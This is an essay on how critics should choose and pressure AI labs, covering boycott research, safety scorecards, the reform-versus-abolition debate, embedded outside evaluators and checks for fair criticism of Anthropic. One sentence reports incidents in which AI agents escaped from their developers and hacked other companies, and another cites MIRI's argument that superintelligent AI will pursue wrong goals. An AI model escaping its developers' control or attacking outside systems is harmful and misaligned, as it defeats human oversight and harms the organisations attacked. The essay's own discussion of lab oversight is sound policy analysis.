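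*Good Firms, Good Targets* (King and McDonnell, 2015), a study of American corporate boycotts from 1990 to 2005, found that companies with better reputations were more likely to face a boycott. So were companies that had made more announcements about their social responsibility in the previous six months. King and McDonnell argue that a virtuous image makes bad behavior more noticeable, and that activists get more attention by attacking a company people admire.

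Sharon Gilad, who reviewed the work for Jotwell, found it troubling that irresponsible companies would face so little pressure to improve. Gilad also allowed for a kinder interpretation, in which such announcements are a poor guide to how a company behaves and activists recognize this. The data may also undercount boycotts of companies with bad reputations, because researchers usually find boycotts through press reports. According to the Kellogg School of Management's description of King's related work on 133 boycotts, those of admired companies drew more coverage.

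A company's reputation is different from its openness to critics. *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics* (McDonnell, King and Soule, 2015) measures openness more directly, following 300 large American companies from 1993 to 2009. Shareholders often submit proposals on social issues, and a company can agree to a proposal, put it to a vote, or ask the regulator for permission to exclude it. The paper scores each company's responses from −1, if it tried to exclude every proposal, to 1, if it agreed to all of them.

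| Company's record | Boycotts per year | Social proposals per year |
|---|---|---|
| Resistant (score below 0) | 0.22 | 1.46 |
| Neutral (score of 0) | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Receptive (score above 0) | 0.08 | 0.63 |

Resistant companies faced more than twice as many proposals as receptive ones, and nearly three times as many boycotts. These are raw averages, and resistant companies were also larger and more often in the news, which attracts activists anyway. The figures for neutral companies are probably misleadingly low, because the three groups cover nearly every year of every company, so the neutral group almost certainly includes companies that nobody had ever challenged. A later paper, *Taking Aim* (McDonnell, Soule and King, 2017), argues that activists have reasons to choose both extremes, because receptive companies give in with little pressure and resistant ones make better villains.

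If labs are like these companies, openness may attract some extra criticism, but stonewalling attracts more. This should reassure anyone who worries that critics punish candor, though it seems to conflict with King and McDonnell's finding about announcements. Activists may object more to companies that advertise their virtue than to companies that negotiate, which would reconcile the two findings.

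In their 2015 study, McDonnell and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether criticism makes companies more or less open. Each extra boycott or proposal in a year raised the odds that a company would publish its first social responsibility report the next year by about 16%, and the odds that it would create a board committee on the subject by about 26%. The first estimate is shaky because it falls just short of statistical significance on the usual two-sided test. They then compared 121 companies that had taken one of these steps with 121 similar companies that hadn't. The first group's openness score rose by 0.23 relative to the comparison group's, about half a standard deviation, and a gap of similar size remained four years later. However, only a little over a third of the 0.23 came from the first group becoming more open, and the rest came from the comparison group becoming less open.

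McDonnell and colleagues give Nike as an example of a resistant company that changed. For years it rejected complaints about sweatshops, saying it didn't own the factories. After protests at more than 40 universities, it adopted a code of conduct in 1999 and audited the factories over 600 times in the next five years. This is encouraging for critics of the worst labs, but the complaints against Nike went back to the 1970s, and a critic who expects superintelligence within a few years can't spend two decades on one company. McDonnell and colleagues also mention evidence that companies have been excluding more shareholder proposals, and suggest that some may be reacting to the number of proposals their earlier openness attracted. If so, criticizing a responsive company too often can make it less responsive.

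Competition may also matter. *Target Selection by Activists and the Structure of Competition* presents a theoretical model of activists choosing between two rival companies. They tend to target the company more inclined to regulate itself, such as the market leader, when the rivals' products are clearly different, and the less inclined one when the products are nearly interchangeable. Many customers can easily switch from one lab's AI model to another's, so the theory probably favors criticizing the more careless lab. But it covers only two companies and assumes that customers care about the issue, and few people seem to choose a chatbot because of its maker's safety framework.

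### Comparing two invented labs

A simple formula helps to show where the two strategies disagree:

priority = lab's share of total risk × chance that criticism moves the lab × share of the lab's risk that the change removes

Suppose Lab A is a responsive market leader, Lab B is a smaller, careless company, and the total risk from all labs is 100 points.

| | Share of total risk | Chance criticism moves it | Share of its risk removed | Priority |
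|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 30 points | 20% | 5% | 0.30 |
| Lab B | 10 points | 3% | 40% | 0.12 |

Criticizing Lab A reduces expected risk more, even though a success at Lab B would remove 4 points of risk and a success at Lab A only 1.5. Lab B becomes the better choice if its chance of moving exceeds 7.5%, the point where its expected reduction equals Lab A's (10 × 7.5% × 40% = 0.30 points). Lab B would also be the better choice if Lab A's staff grew tired of frequent criticism and Lab A's chance of moving fell below 8%.

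Imitation by other labs would strengthen the case for criticizing Lab A. If the remaining labs, which account for the other 60 points, copy Lab A's change half the time and cut their own risk by the same 5%, that adds 20% × 50% × 60 × 5% = 0.30. This doubles Lab A's priority, and Lab B would need a 15% chance of changing to match it. The argument for criticizing responsive labs therefore depends heavily on the "race to the top", the theory that careful labs lead their rivals to become more careful.

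Nobody knows any of these inputs for real labs. People can't agree on the total risk, let alone each lab's share. One forum commenter guessed that most AI companies care 10% as much about safety as they should, and Anthropic 15%. The commenter still thought there was a substantial chance that Anthropic did the most harm of any lab, because its reputation could create a false sense of security and prevent good regulation.

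Boycotts offer a rough comparison for how often criticism changes a company's behavior. McDonnell and colleagues found that 22% of the 210 boycotts in their data won a concession, and King's earlier work found about 25%. A forum post will usually succeed less often than a boycott big enough to reach the newspapers. King (2008) found that boycotts were more likely to succeed when they attracted a lot of media attention, especially if the company's reputation and sales had already suffered. A rapidly growing lab may therefore be hard to influence even if its staff are sympathetic.

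The share of risk removed is probably the hardest input to estimate, since a lab can meet a demand without becoming any safer. If each of the three guesses is too high by a factor of three, the result is too high by a factor of 27, which is much larger than Lab A's 2.5-fold lead over Lab B. Critics can't use the formula to choose a lab, so it is mainly useful for finding out what two critics disagree about.

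### The complaints about Grok 4

In July 2025, researchers at two of the more responsive labs criticized xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and one of the less responsive labs. xAI released its Grok 4 model on July 9 without publishing any account of its safety testing. A day earlier, the Grok chatbot had posted antisemitic messages on X and called itself "MechaHitler".

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who was working on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety for Grok 4 "completely irresponsible". He wanted a system card, and complained that nobody outside xAI could tell what safety training the model had received. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the launch reckless. He conceded that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had problems with their own releases, but said that they at least tested models for dangers beforehand and wrote down what they found. xAI had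 not published results from any such tests, but Dan Hendrycks, who advised the company on safety, replied that it had tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities.

xAI published a model card on August 20, six weeks after the release, together with a new version of its risk management framework. The card covered how often Grok 4 refused harmful requests, how easily hidden instructions could hijack it, how honest it was under pressure, and how much it knew that could help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

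This was close to what Barak and Marks had asked for, so their complaints may have helped. But xAI had other reasons to publish. It had released a draft framework in February, and Stein-Perlman noted at the time that the draft applied only to future models "not currently in development". xAI had set itself a deadline of about three months for a final version and missed it. European Union rules on general-purpose AI also took effect on August 2. The researchers probably did no more than speed up publication.

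The main objection was that the critics worked for xAI's competitors. Musk was also suing OpenAI at the time. Barak acknowledged that he had hesitated to speak because he worked for a competitor, but said his complaint wasn't about competition. The two companies that employed the critics were also open to criticism. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model.

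Anyone could check that xAI hadn't published a system card, so the researchers' conflict of interest doesn't affect whether the complaint was true, but it might well have affected which complaint they chose. People who work at a lab will notice the faults that their employer doesn't share, and they risk little by pointing them out. Marks reduced this problem by admitting that the other labs had faults too. A rival's employee can go further and ask for a rule that would also bind their own company, such as publishing a system card on the day of every major release.

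Criticism from competitors still has a place, because a lab like xAI has few safety researchers of its own to complain, and outsiders with limited time tend to choose more promising targets. The researchers got the document they had asked for, but there is little sign that it changed how xAI works. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December, gave xAI some credit for its progress toward a proper framework. By the following summer, reviewers for the next edition saw no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team and found no procedure connecting its danger thresholds to decisions about releasing models.

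### Criticizing every lab on one scale

A scorecard partly avoids the problem of choosing because it grades every lab, so a careless lab can't avoid criticism by being unresponsive. People worry that targeting responsive labs discourages openness, but publishing more usually raises a lab's grade on a scorecard.

#### AI Lab Watch

Zach Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch alone. He listed actions AI companies could take to improve safety, grouped them into categories, and scored each company on them using public information. He weighted the actions and categories by how much they mattered for safety and how much they revealed about a company. Stein-Perlman (2025) described the scores and weights as "largely judgment calls".

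None of the seven companies scored above 5% on preparing to protect models from the world's most capable hackers, and five scored zero, according to a copy of Stein-Perlman's site. Elsewhere, he rated Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind above all other AI companies, but faulted OpenAI for rushed testing.

The first version of the scorecard, from 2024, drew detailed objections from a critic whose organization had co-sponsored SB 1047. The critic thought it concentrated on AI systems escaping human control and neglected dangers such as biological weapons. A company got twice as many points for having someone research how to supervise very capable AI as for having people attack its models to find weaknesses, although outsiders can assess the second much more easily. The critic also thought the scorecard gave too much credit for promises, wrongly rated startups above experienced technology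 giants on security, and ignored how companies lobbied on legislation. The critic considered the scorecard too idiosyncratic to put social pressure on anyone.

Stein-Perlman welcomed the feedback and agreed that the scorecard handled companies that release their models' weights badly. He rebuilt it from scratch in May 2025. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (Stein-Perlman, 2025), he wrote that he still didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. Anthropic's Zac Hatfield-Dodds asked why, in that case, it displayed so many numbers. Stein-Perlman answered that they were much better than nothing, and better than any existing substitute. Both had a point, since people who would never read the underlying information will remember a percentage. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, so its scores don't reflect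 what the labs have done since.

#### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a larger project. Its newest edition, published in July, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff gathered public evidence up to June 3 and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best, and could weight the indicators within a domain however they liked. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score, where a C is 2.0 and an A is 4.0.

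| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F |
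| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F |

Small differences in these grades mean little. OpenAI dropped from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but missed the higher grade by only 0.02. The large gap between the top three companies and the rest is more convincing, and Stein-Perlman found the same gap. But the two scorecards aren't fully independent, because the institute used AI Lab Watch's records of the companies' safety research.

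The domain weights affect the middle of the ranking more than the top. Anthropic led in five of the six domains, so it would stay first under almost any weighting. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, but without the current harms domain, where it got an F, it would be roughly level with Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The institute had just added indicators on safety incidents and military use to that domain, so some of xAI's fall might reflect a change in what the index measures. The domains are weighted equally, but existential safety has four indicators and information sharing has ten. If reviewers treat the indicators within each domain equally, one about existential safety counts two and a half times as much as one about information sharing.

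The dispute over military use was more serious. The reviewers criticized Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed about 120 children. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, called it a contradiction that the same company topped the rankings. Dario Amodei said he didn't know how the military had used Anthropic's system, but that the use didn't cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. Anthropic still got the best grade for current harms, a domain that also includes four sets of safety benchmarks and questions about privacy and watermarking. A reader who thinks helping to select military targets matters more than all of these would rank the companies differently, and no method of averaging the grades can resolve that disagreement.

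Some of the criteria favor the institute's own views. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organized by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence. Companies also get credit for answering the institute's survey. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, but one, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, which OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before. Another, David Krueger, founded Evitable, which takes a hard line against the labs. Individual grades are confidential, so readers can't check how either reviewer graded OpenAI. The company still came second, which suggests that any bias wasn't large.

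The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies say about themselves, and that poor disclosure is hard to distinguish from poor safety. A lab that does good safety work in secret will therefore get a worse grade than it deserves, and a lab that writes good documents may get a better one. Critics who want labs to be more open may find this acceptable, but a low score is still stronger evidence of secrecy than of recklessness.

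It is also unclear whether grades influence the companies that most need to improve. The Future of Life Institute wants the index to create reputational pressure. This may have affected Meta, which published a fuller safety framework and rose from sixth place to fourth, though American and European legal deadlines were also approaching. xAI, by contrast, failed for the first time to return the survey, and Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't return it either.

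Two newer projects measure how AI models behave rather than how companies do. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports large differences in how safely leading models act as autonomous agents, with openly downloadable models doing worst. Companies can't improve these results just by publishing better policies. But a company whose model refuses every harmful request may still have no plan for superintelligence.

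#### Using a scorecard to choose a target

A scorecard can also help a critic who has time to write about only one lab. The index lists what each company should fix, and the problems differ from company to company. OpenAI's leaders can override its internal safety advisory group. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear who could stop a release without the executives' agreement. Meta actively enforces a non-disparagement agreement, which undermines an otherwise reasonable whistleblowing policy. Someone who cares most about employees' freedom to speak might therefore start with Meta, even though the safety community focuses much of its attention on other companies.

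When several labs share a fault, a critic can name all of them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with the reviewers' finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. A post that blames only Anthropic would give readers a false impression of the other three. Naming all four takes one more sentence and makes it harder for any of them to dismiss the complaint as an attack by a competitor's friends.

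## Choosing what to demand: reform of the labs or an end to what they do

Reformist critics ask labs to build advanced AI more safely, for instance by testing it more thoroughly or giving outside evaluators access. Abolitionist critics say that no company should be building superintelligent AI, and ask the labs to stop. Many people would welcome both, but one demand can undercut the other. A critic who tells Congress that better testing would make a model acceptable, for example, concedes that the labs' work can be made safe enough to continue, which abolitionists deny.

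### What each side has to defend

| Question | What a reformist needs to be true | What an abolitionist needs to be true |
|---|---|---|
| How hard is alignment? | Labs can manage it with enough care and time | Care won't be enough with anything like current methods |
| Could governments halt the race? | A halt is too unlikely to be worth most of the effort | The chance is high enough to justify the effort |
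| Does a careful lab at the frontier lower total risk? | It improves its rivals or will use its lead well | It speeds up the race more than it improves safety |

MIRI makes the best-known case that alignment is too hard for the labs. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that AI will keep improving past human level, that superintelligent AI will very likely pursue goals, and that those goals will very likely be the wrong ones. They expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligent AI with roughly today's understanding. If they are right, a lab can't make its work acceptable by being careful. Tests can show that a model is dangerous without showing how to build a safe one, and a lab can't learn from a mistake that kills everyone.

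Dario Amodei rejects this picture. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that building AI is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how developers train, inspect and restrain their models. Care surely makes some difference, but that doesn't answer MIRI, since careful work might cut the danger from 95% to 85% and still leave a project that nobody should attempt. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic looks great to people who believe its methods can solve the problem, but that things look grim, whichever lab is ahead, to people who think the problem goes well beyond those methods.

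Views about alignment also determine how much the odds of a halt matter. Suppose a continued race has a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe, reforms would lower this to 40%, and a halt would lower it to 5%. A reform campaign with an even chance of success reduces expected risk by 5 points (0.5 × 10). A campaign for a halt would need about an 11% chance of success to match it (0.11 × 45 ≈ 5). Now suppose alignment is so hard that the race has a 90% chance of ending in catastrophe and reforms would lower this only to 88%. The reform campaign now reduces expected risk by 1 point, and the campaign for a halt would need only a 1.2% chance of success to match it. Telling someone in MIRI's circle that a ban is unlikely therefore won't do much to change their mind.

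A halt has probably become more likely, though a treaty that China would sign is still a long way off. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) recalls that the safety community mostly dismissed a global pause until about 2023, when ChatGPT drew public attention to AI. In 2025, MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book against building superintelligence. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that the book was an instant bestseller and that a congressman held it up in Congress.

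Alexander also describes how a careful lab could help if there is no global pause. Companies that take alignment seriously would stop together for as long as their joint lead over the next, less careful company allowed. They would use AI close to superintelligence to do alignment research, then release a system they hoped was safe just before the rival caught up. Alexander calls this plan dangerous and prefers a global pause, but wants to keep the plan as a backup. In the essay, Alexander argues against the view that a safety-minded company must stop on its own, and its employees must quit, even if the race would continue without them.

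The backup plan works only if careful labs have a lead. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, believes Anthropic is following a version of it and will end up with less than a month to spare. Recent releases fit that estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one broad index of ability and came close on another. Released models are an imperfect guide because labs also have stronger, unreleased ones. If Anthropic and OpenAI paused together, the gap between them wouldn't matter, but they would have to trust each other.

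Anthropic's strategy may make such trust harder. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) argues that Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier by saying it can't trust anyone else to lead. This gives it an incentive to think badly of its competitors, because the more it trusted them, the weaker its reason for racing would be. Zarkesh believes Anthropic has significantly sped up the race, partly by pressuring OpenAI and Google to focus on AI that improves itself. Zarkesh also says it set important precedents for safety and transparency, and CA23, another critic, concedes that it has probably improved some of its competitors' practices. Nobody has a good way to weigh these benefits against the harm of a faster race.

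### Asking lab staff to support a ban

Bagiński and Buteau's LessWrong post *Safety researchers should take a public stance* (2025) asked lab employees who worry about extinction to openly support a ban. Employees can do this without resigning, so it is an easier request to meet than a demand to quit.

Some employees who responded agreed at least in part. One at OpenAI wrote that racing to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to keep it from killing everyone seemed "really bad". A researcher who makes Anthropic's models more capable called the world's approach "incredibly reckless", and was about 70% confident that a global moratorium lasting decades would be an improvement. The researcher would probably have quit if many people at other labs had felt the same way and could be trusted to act on it, but didn't believe they could.

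Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave the most detailed case against the request. He thought a ban was politically out of reach, and that governments would probably implement one badly even if some powerful people supported it. If he campaigned for a policy, he would choose one more likely to happen. He also didn't think alignment was so hard that every current plan was doomed. An OpenAI employee added that a general pause would deprive people of AI's benefits, and that computing power would keep accumulating in the meantime, so AI might advance suddenly when the pause ended. But the employee was happy to support a ban limited to dangerous superintelligence.

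Nanda also worried about the effects of public statements inside a lab. He expected that a researcher who kept calling for a shutdown on podcasts would lose permission to give interviews, and would risk being fired only if they ignored the company's instructions. He thought the greater harm would come if senior managers began to see safety researchers as radical troublemakers, because managers might then stop listening to them about matters they could actually affect, such as which training techniques to use. He suggested writing internal memos and speaking up in company-wide chat channels to get colleagues' attention without attracting journalists.

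Soares replied that a researcher could mention in a friendly aside, before or after discussing technical work, that the situation was crazy and that stopping would be better. He wasn't asking for two-hour denunciations. If a lab wouldn't allow even an aside, he thought its safety researchers were helping to mislead the public and would do better to leave and explain why. A former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind sided with Soares. This person recalled being afraid to speak publicly while at OpenAI, often without being able to name a concrete reason, and had come to think that quiet influence may strengthen the taboo against honesty.

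Nanda's objection is strongest for people with influence over senior managers, which he may well have. It is weaker for a junior researcher whom executives don't consult, although that researcher's opinion would also attract less attention. Nanda and Soares also disagreed about numbers. Nanda said he would be "pretty shocked" if more than 50 lab employees asked for everyone, including their own employer, to be shut down. Soares thought that a dozen respected people at a single lab would be enough to change what their colleagues felt able to say.

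### What reformists now ask for

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter suggests that lab staff will speak out in large numbers when the request is moderate and many others join them. It doesn't refute Nanda's prediction, because the signers asked for a way to slow down, not for their employers to close.

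There is also little sign that the letter hardened managers against its signers. About six weeks later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for AI companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up, citing the speed of recent progress as one reason. In January, Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, had complained about people who demanded "extreme actions" without the evidence to justify them. Mowshowitz's response, *On The Adolescence of Technology*, faulted him for affirming his commitment to racing on the grounds that others would go ahead regardless. Amodei's position changed during the year. The letter may have contributed, as may the incidents that summer in which AI agents escaped from their developers and hacked other companies.

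In October, Anthropic defended its leaked draft bill in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, saying the pacing ideas were so new that it was still working out whether they could become policy. On November 30, Amodei published principles for legislation, which Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *AI #197* as a five-part vision. The law would require frontier labs to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block risky training. Labs would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

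Anthropic took some steps without waiting for a law. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment, though smaller-scale research continued. It paused general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. The shortest wait Amodei wants the law to impose is more than four times as long, which gives some idea of how much more a lab will accept if its rivals must do the same.

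The six-week delay will probably postpone dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks. The AI Futures Project modeled it in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) and estimated a median postponement of two to three days. Critics who demand only "a six-week delay" could therefore get one and achieve almost nothing, so they would do better to specify which research has to stop.

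Zarkesh gives Anthropic much credit for these steps but wants it to cooperate more with other labs. The letter praises OpenAI for publishing its models' perplexity losses, which measure how badly a model predicts text. These figures, which labs normally guard closely, could serve as a shared measure of how fast labs are advancing. But Zarkesh admits that they are only a rough guide to danger, because later training and safeguards also affect what a model does. OpenAI may also favor this measure out of self-interest.

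Other critics object to letting the labs set the pace at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning it and doubts that the industry should regulate itself. A company in the lead has a reason to want a slower race. Karpf was writing about Amodei's September essay. In November, Amodei proposed a power to block training, which would give the government at least some of the decisions.

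### Judging Anthropic by its leaders' beliefs

Abolitionists were less impressed by the September call. In November, the day after the MisAnthropic Statement appeared, Soares (2026) argued in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that the company fails by its own leaders' standards. He was unsure whether lab leaders can justify building something they admit might destroy humanity by arguing that others would do it less safely. But he was confident that anyone who takes on the job has an even greater responsibility to do everything they can to "change the circumstances".

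He also accused Anthropic of communicating badly. In September, the television interviewer Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. According to Soares, Amodei changed the subject to Jacob Coxon and insisted that Coxon's concerns weren't primarily about Anthropic, which Coxon disputed almost immediately. Amodei came closest to answering when he said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high".

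In his exchange with Nanda, Soares had already said he wanted a lab to state that it is building this technology only because others are allowed to, and to ask governments to shut down every lab, including itself. Anthropic could do this immediately and keep training models until a government acted. The aim is abolitionist, because Soares wants the race to end, but the demand requires candor and political effort from Anthropic rather than the unilateral stop that Alexander attacks. An Anthropic employee who thinks quitting would be pointless could still support it.

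Soares's argument depends on what Amodei believes, though it doesn't require anyone to accept MIRI's view of alignment. A LessWrong post, *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, suggests that Amodei doesn't expect AI to become as powerful as people like Soares do. The post reports that several employees confirmed he takes the idea less seriously than they do. This is secondhand, and its author admits that the post wasn't very well written. But if it is right, Amodei is being more consistent than Soares thinks, and Soares would have to persuade him that he is wrong about superintelligence.

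Amodei's November proposals came out 11 days after Soares's article and meet part of its standard. Amodei is trying to change the circumstances by asking for a law that would let the government block his own company's training, but he isn't asking it to stop everyone. Someone could sincerely have written the same essay believing that slower, more careful development would turn out well. But a person who thinks the world would be better off if all the labs stopped would have no reason to oppose a general pause.

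### What each camp says about the other

Abolitionists accuse reformists of lending the labs legitimacy. They argue that most people can see it is foolish to claim AI poses no danger, but that a company promising gradual development and thorough testing sounds responsible. Legislators may then conclude that there is an acceptable way to continue and treat anyone who wants to stop as an extremist. One critic of responsible scaling policies complained that Amodei had already used them to portray a moratorium as extreme. Another feared that, after a serious accident, Anthropic's approach would let people call for more testing instead of a halt.

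Reformists reply that abolitionists give up achievable gains. Alexander complains that people want to throw away a backup plan for a tiny improvement in the odds of a global pause, or for none. On this view, if the most safety-minded lab closes and the others continue, the people who cared most will have no influence over the final stages. Nanda argues that advocates have limited time, and he would rather they spent it on policies that governments might adopt.

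Abolitionists doubt that these smaller policies would be enough. One challenged opponents on LessWrong to name any measure from an AI company or an Open Philanthropy grantee that could stop unsafe AI development. Someone answered with SB 1047, the vetoed California bill. Its veto suggests that reforms strong enough to satisfy an abolitionist may be nearly as hard to pass as a ban.

### Testing both charges on evaluators inside the labs

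Placing outside evaluators in labs is a good test of these accusations, because labs have begun doing it. Anthropic has given a METR team access similar to an employee's, and Mowshowitz mentions that OpenAI now has "somewhat embedded evaluators".

The charge about legitimacy is partly right, because Anthropic has gained respectability from the arrangement. Even Zarkesh, who is no longer confident that the world is better off because Anthropic exists, lists embedded evaluators among the company's meaningful sacrifices. METR can't stop a training run, so the public may feel reassured that experts are watching while the company does what it would have done anyway. But METR soon used its position to say that Anthropic had plausibly crossed a warning threshold without acknowledging it, which does not help Anthropic look responsible.

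Whether evaluators delay stronger rules depends on what else a lab asks for. Amodei's November proposals combine evaluators with a government power to block training, which counts against the abolitionists' suspicion. The leaked draft bill fits the suspicion much better, because it would have had evaluators report imminent dangers but made it hard for the government to act on them.

The charge that abolitionists forfeit gains is weaker here. Anthropic and OpenAI accepted evaluators while protesters and MIRI were demanding far more, so those demands evidently didn't prevent the reform. They may even have made it look moderate, though that is hard to establish. The charge would be fair against an abolitionist who campaigned to keep evaluators out on the grounds that they make a lab look good. It is also stronger against the demand that safety-minded employees quit. Outside evaluators need people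 who will explain how the company's systems work and where to look for trouble, and the employees most worried about extinction are probably the most willing to help.

Abolitionists also have reasons to want evaluators. METR's finding that AI may have roughly doubled the speed of Anthropic's research is useful evidence for anyone who wants to stop AI from building its successors. A halt would also need inspectors, because no country or company would keep to it for long without a way to check that the others had stopped. Alexander says a global pause requires technology for verifying a treaty. Zarkesh expects that even with outside evaluators, labs will have to make judgment calls and trust one another to respect the spirit of an agreement. Evaluators who had spent a year inside the labs would know where those judgment calls arise.

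A critic from either camp could therefore ask for evaluators who may publish their conclusions and who must report serious dangers to an authority that can halt training. A reformist could guard against lending the lab legitimacy by adding that the evaluators' presence doesn't make superintelligence safe to build. An abolitionist could ask that the evaluators confirm any pause a lab announces. Anthropic's current delay would be an easy first case, because METR already has people inside the company who could check that it doesn't begin pretraining its next model before January.

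## Checking that a criticism is accurate and fair

Critics who want a lab to reform and critics who want it to close both have to say what it did wrong. A mistake there is expensive, because the lab can answer the mistake and ignore everything else. Critics can avoid most mistakes by working through seven checks before they publish:

1. State the exact conduct, including who did it and when. Readers can verify "removed this sentence from its policy in October 2024", but not "abandoned safety".
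2. Find the text of the promise the lab is supposed to have broken, and any clause that lets the lab change it.
3. Separate the facts from what they suggest, and keep guesses about motive apart from both.
4. Ask the lab for its answer, and report that answer in terms the lab would recognize.
5. Disclose one's own ties, including friendships and shares in rival labs.
6. Compare the conduct with what other labs did in the same situation.
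7. Correct errors where readers will see them, and say what changed.

The same checks work on other people's criticism. Two long forum posts from 2025 are useful for practice because people with inside knowledge replied to both. One argued that Anthropic is untrustworthy unless its governance changes. The other argued that the company's leading researchers had acted as "moderate accelerationists" who sped up AI and gave flawed safety reasons for it.

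### Anthropic's policy changes and lobbying

The best-supported claim in the untrustworthiness post concerns the Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorts models into safety levels with stricter safeguards at each higher level. In the 2023 version, Anthropic committed to define the tests for level 4 before it first trained a level 3 model. Version 2.0, published in October 2024, dropped this commitment, and according to the author neither the announcement nor the list of changes mentioned the removal. Anthropic acknowledged it in the list of changes for version 2.1, but wrongly implied that the commitment had lasted until then. Anthropic also dropped, without mentioning it, a promise to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause training.

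Anyone can check this by comparing the versions, but they will find that Anthropic quietly dropped a commitment, which isn't quite the same as breaking one. The company rewrote the policy, as its own process allowed, before it released a model under level 3 safeguards. Critics can reasonably answer that a promise means little if its maker can drop it when it becomes hard to keep. One critic made this point to an Anthropic employee who had listed a "severe or willful violation" of the policy among the reasons they would quit. The critic couldn't see what would count as a violation if a rewrite never did.

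The author's claims about SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, are harder to assess. The author said that Anthropic lobbied hard to weaken the bill, tried to kill it, and behaved better than other companies only because its own staff pushed back. A defender of the company rated the three claims "complicated, false, and false".

The first claim comes from Anthropic's letter to legislators. The company asked, among other things, that California's attorney general be able to sue only once a catastrophe was imminent or had happened. By the author's count, legislators granted five of the company's nine requests in full and three in part. This counts as weakening the bill in the ordinary sense of the word, although the defender argued, as Amodei later did, that a weaker version was more likely to become law.

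The claim that Anthropic tried to kill the bill depends on how one interprets the amendments it proposed. They touched on the work of every committee in the legislature, which would have given each committee another chance to stop the bill. Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, called this a cynical procedural move. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company wanted to refocus the bill on frontier safety. Amendments can expose a bill to more committees without anyone intending it, and much of the remaining evidence comes from unnamed sources. The evidence supports a narrower criticism, that Anthropic got most of what it asked for and sent the governor a mildly favorable letter, but never formally supported the bill.

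The author went further in a section on New York's RAISE Act, another bill on frontier AI, and used the section's heading to accuse Jack Clark, Anthropic's policy chief, of lying. Clark had written that the bill's fines posed "a real risk to smaller companies". The bill applied only to models that took more than $100 million of computing to train, so the statement was misleading at best. But calling it a lie requires knowing what Clark believed. The author reasoned that Clark must have known about the threshold, which is plausible, but Clark might have been thinking of companies that are small only compared with Google. Quoting the statement next to the threshold would have been enough, and would have given Anthropic much less to object to.

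The post poses questions for Anthropic's leaders to answer publicly but doesn't mention asking them before publication. Asking earlier might have helped with an unsourced claim that Clark pressed Representative Jay Obernolte in December 2024 to override state AI laws. One reader said the claim was impossible to evaluate without knowing what Obernolte was already planning. If Obernolte had raised the idea himself, Clark's role would look quite different.

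The author handled corrections better. The post originally quoted an Anthropic employee as saying in 2023 that the company wanted to stay near the front in AI capabilities but not at the very front. A reader pointed out that the quoted words were another person's recollection of what the employee had said. The author checked with that person, deleted the quotation, and apologized to readers in the comments.

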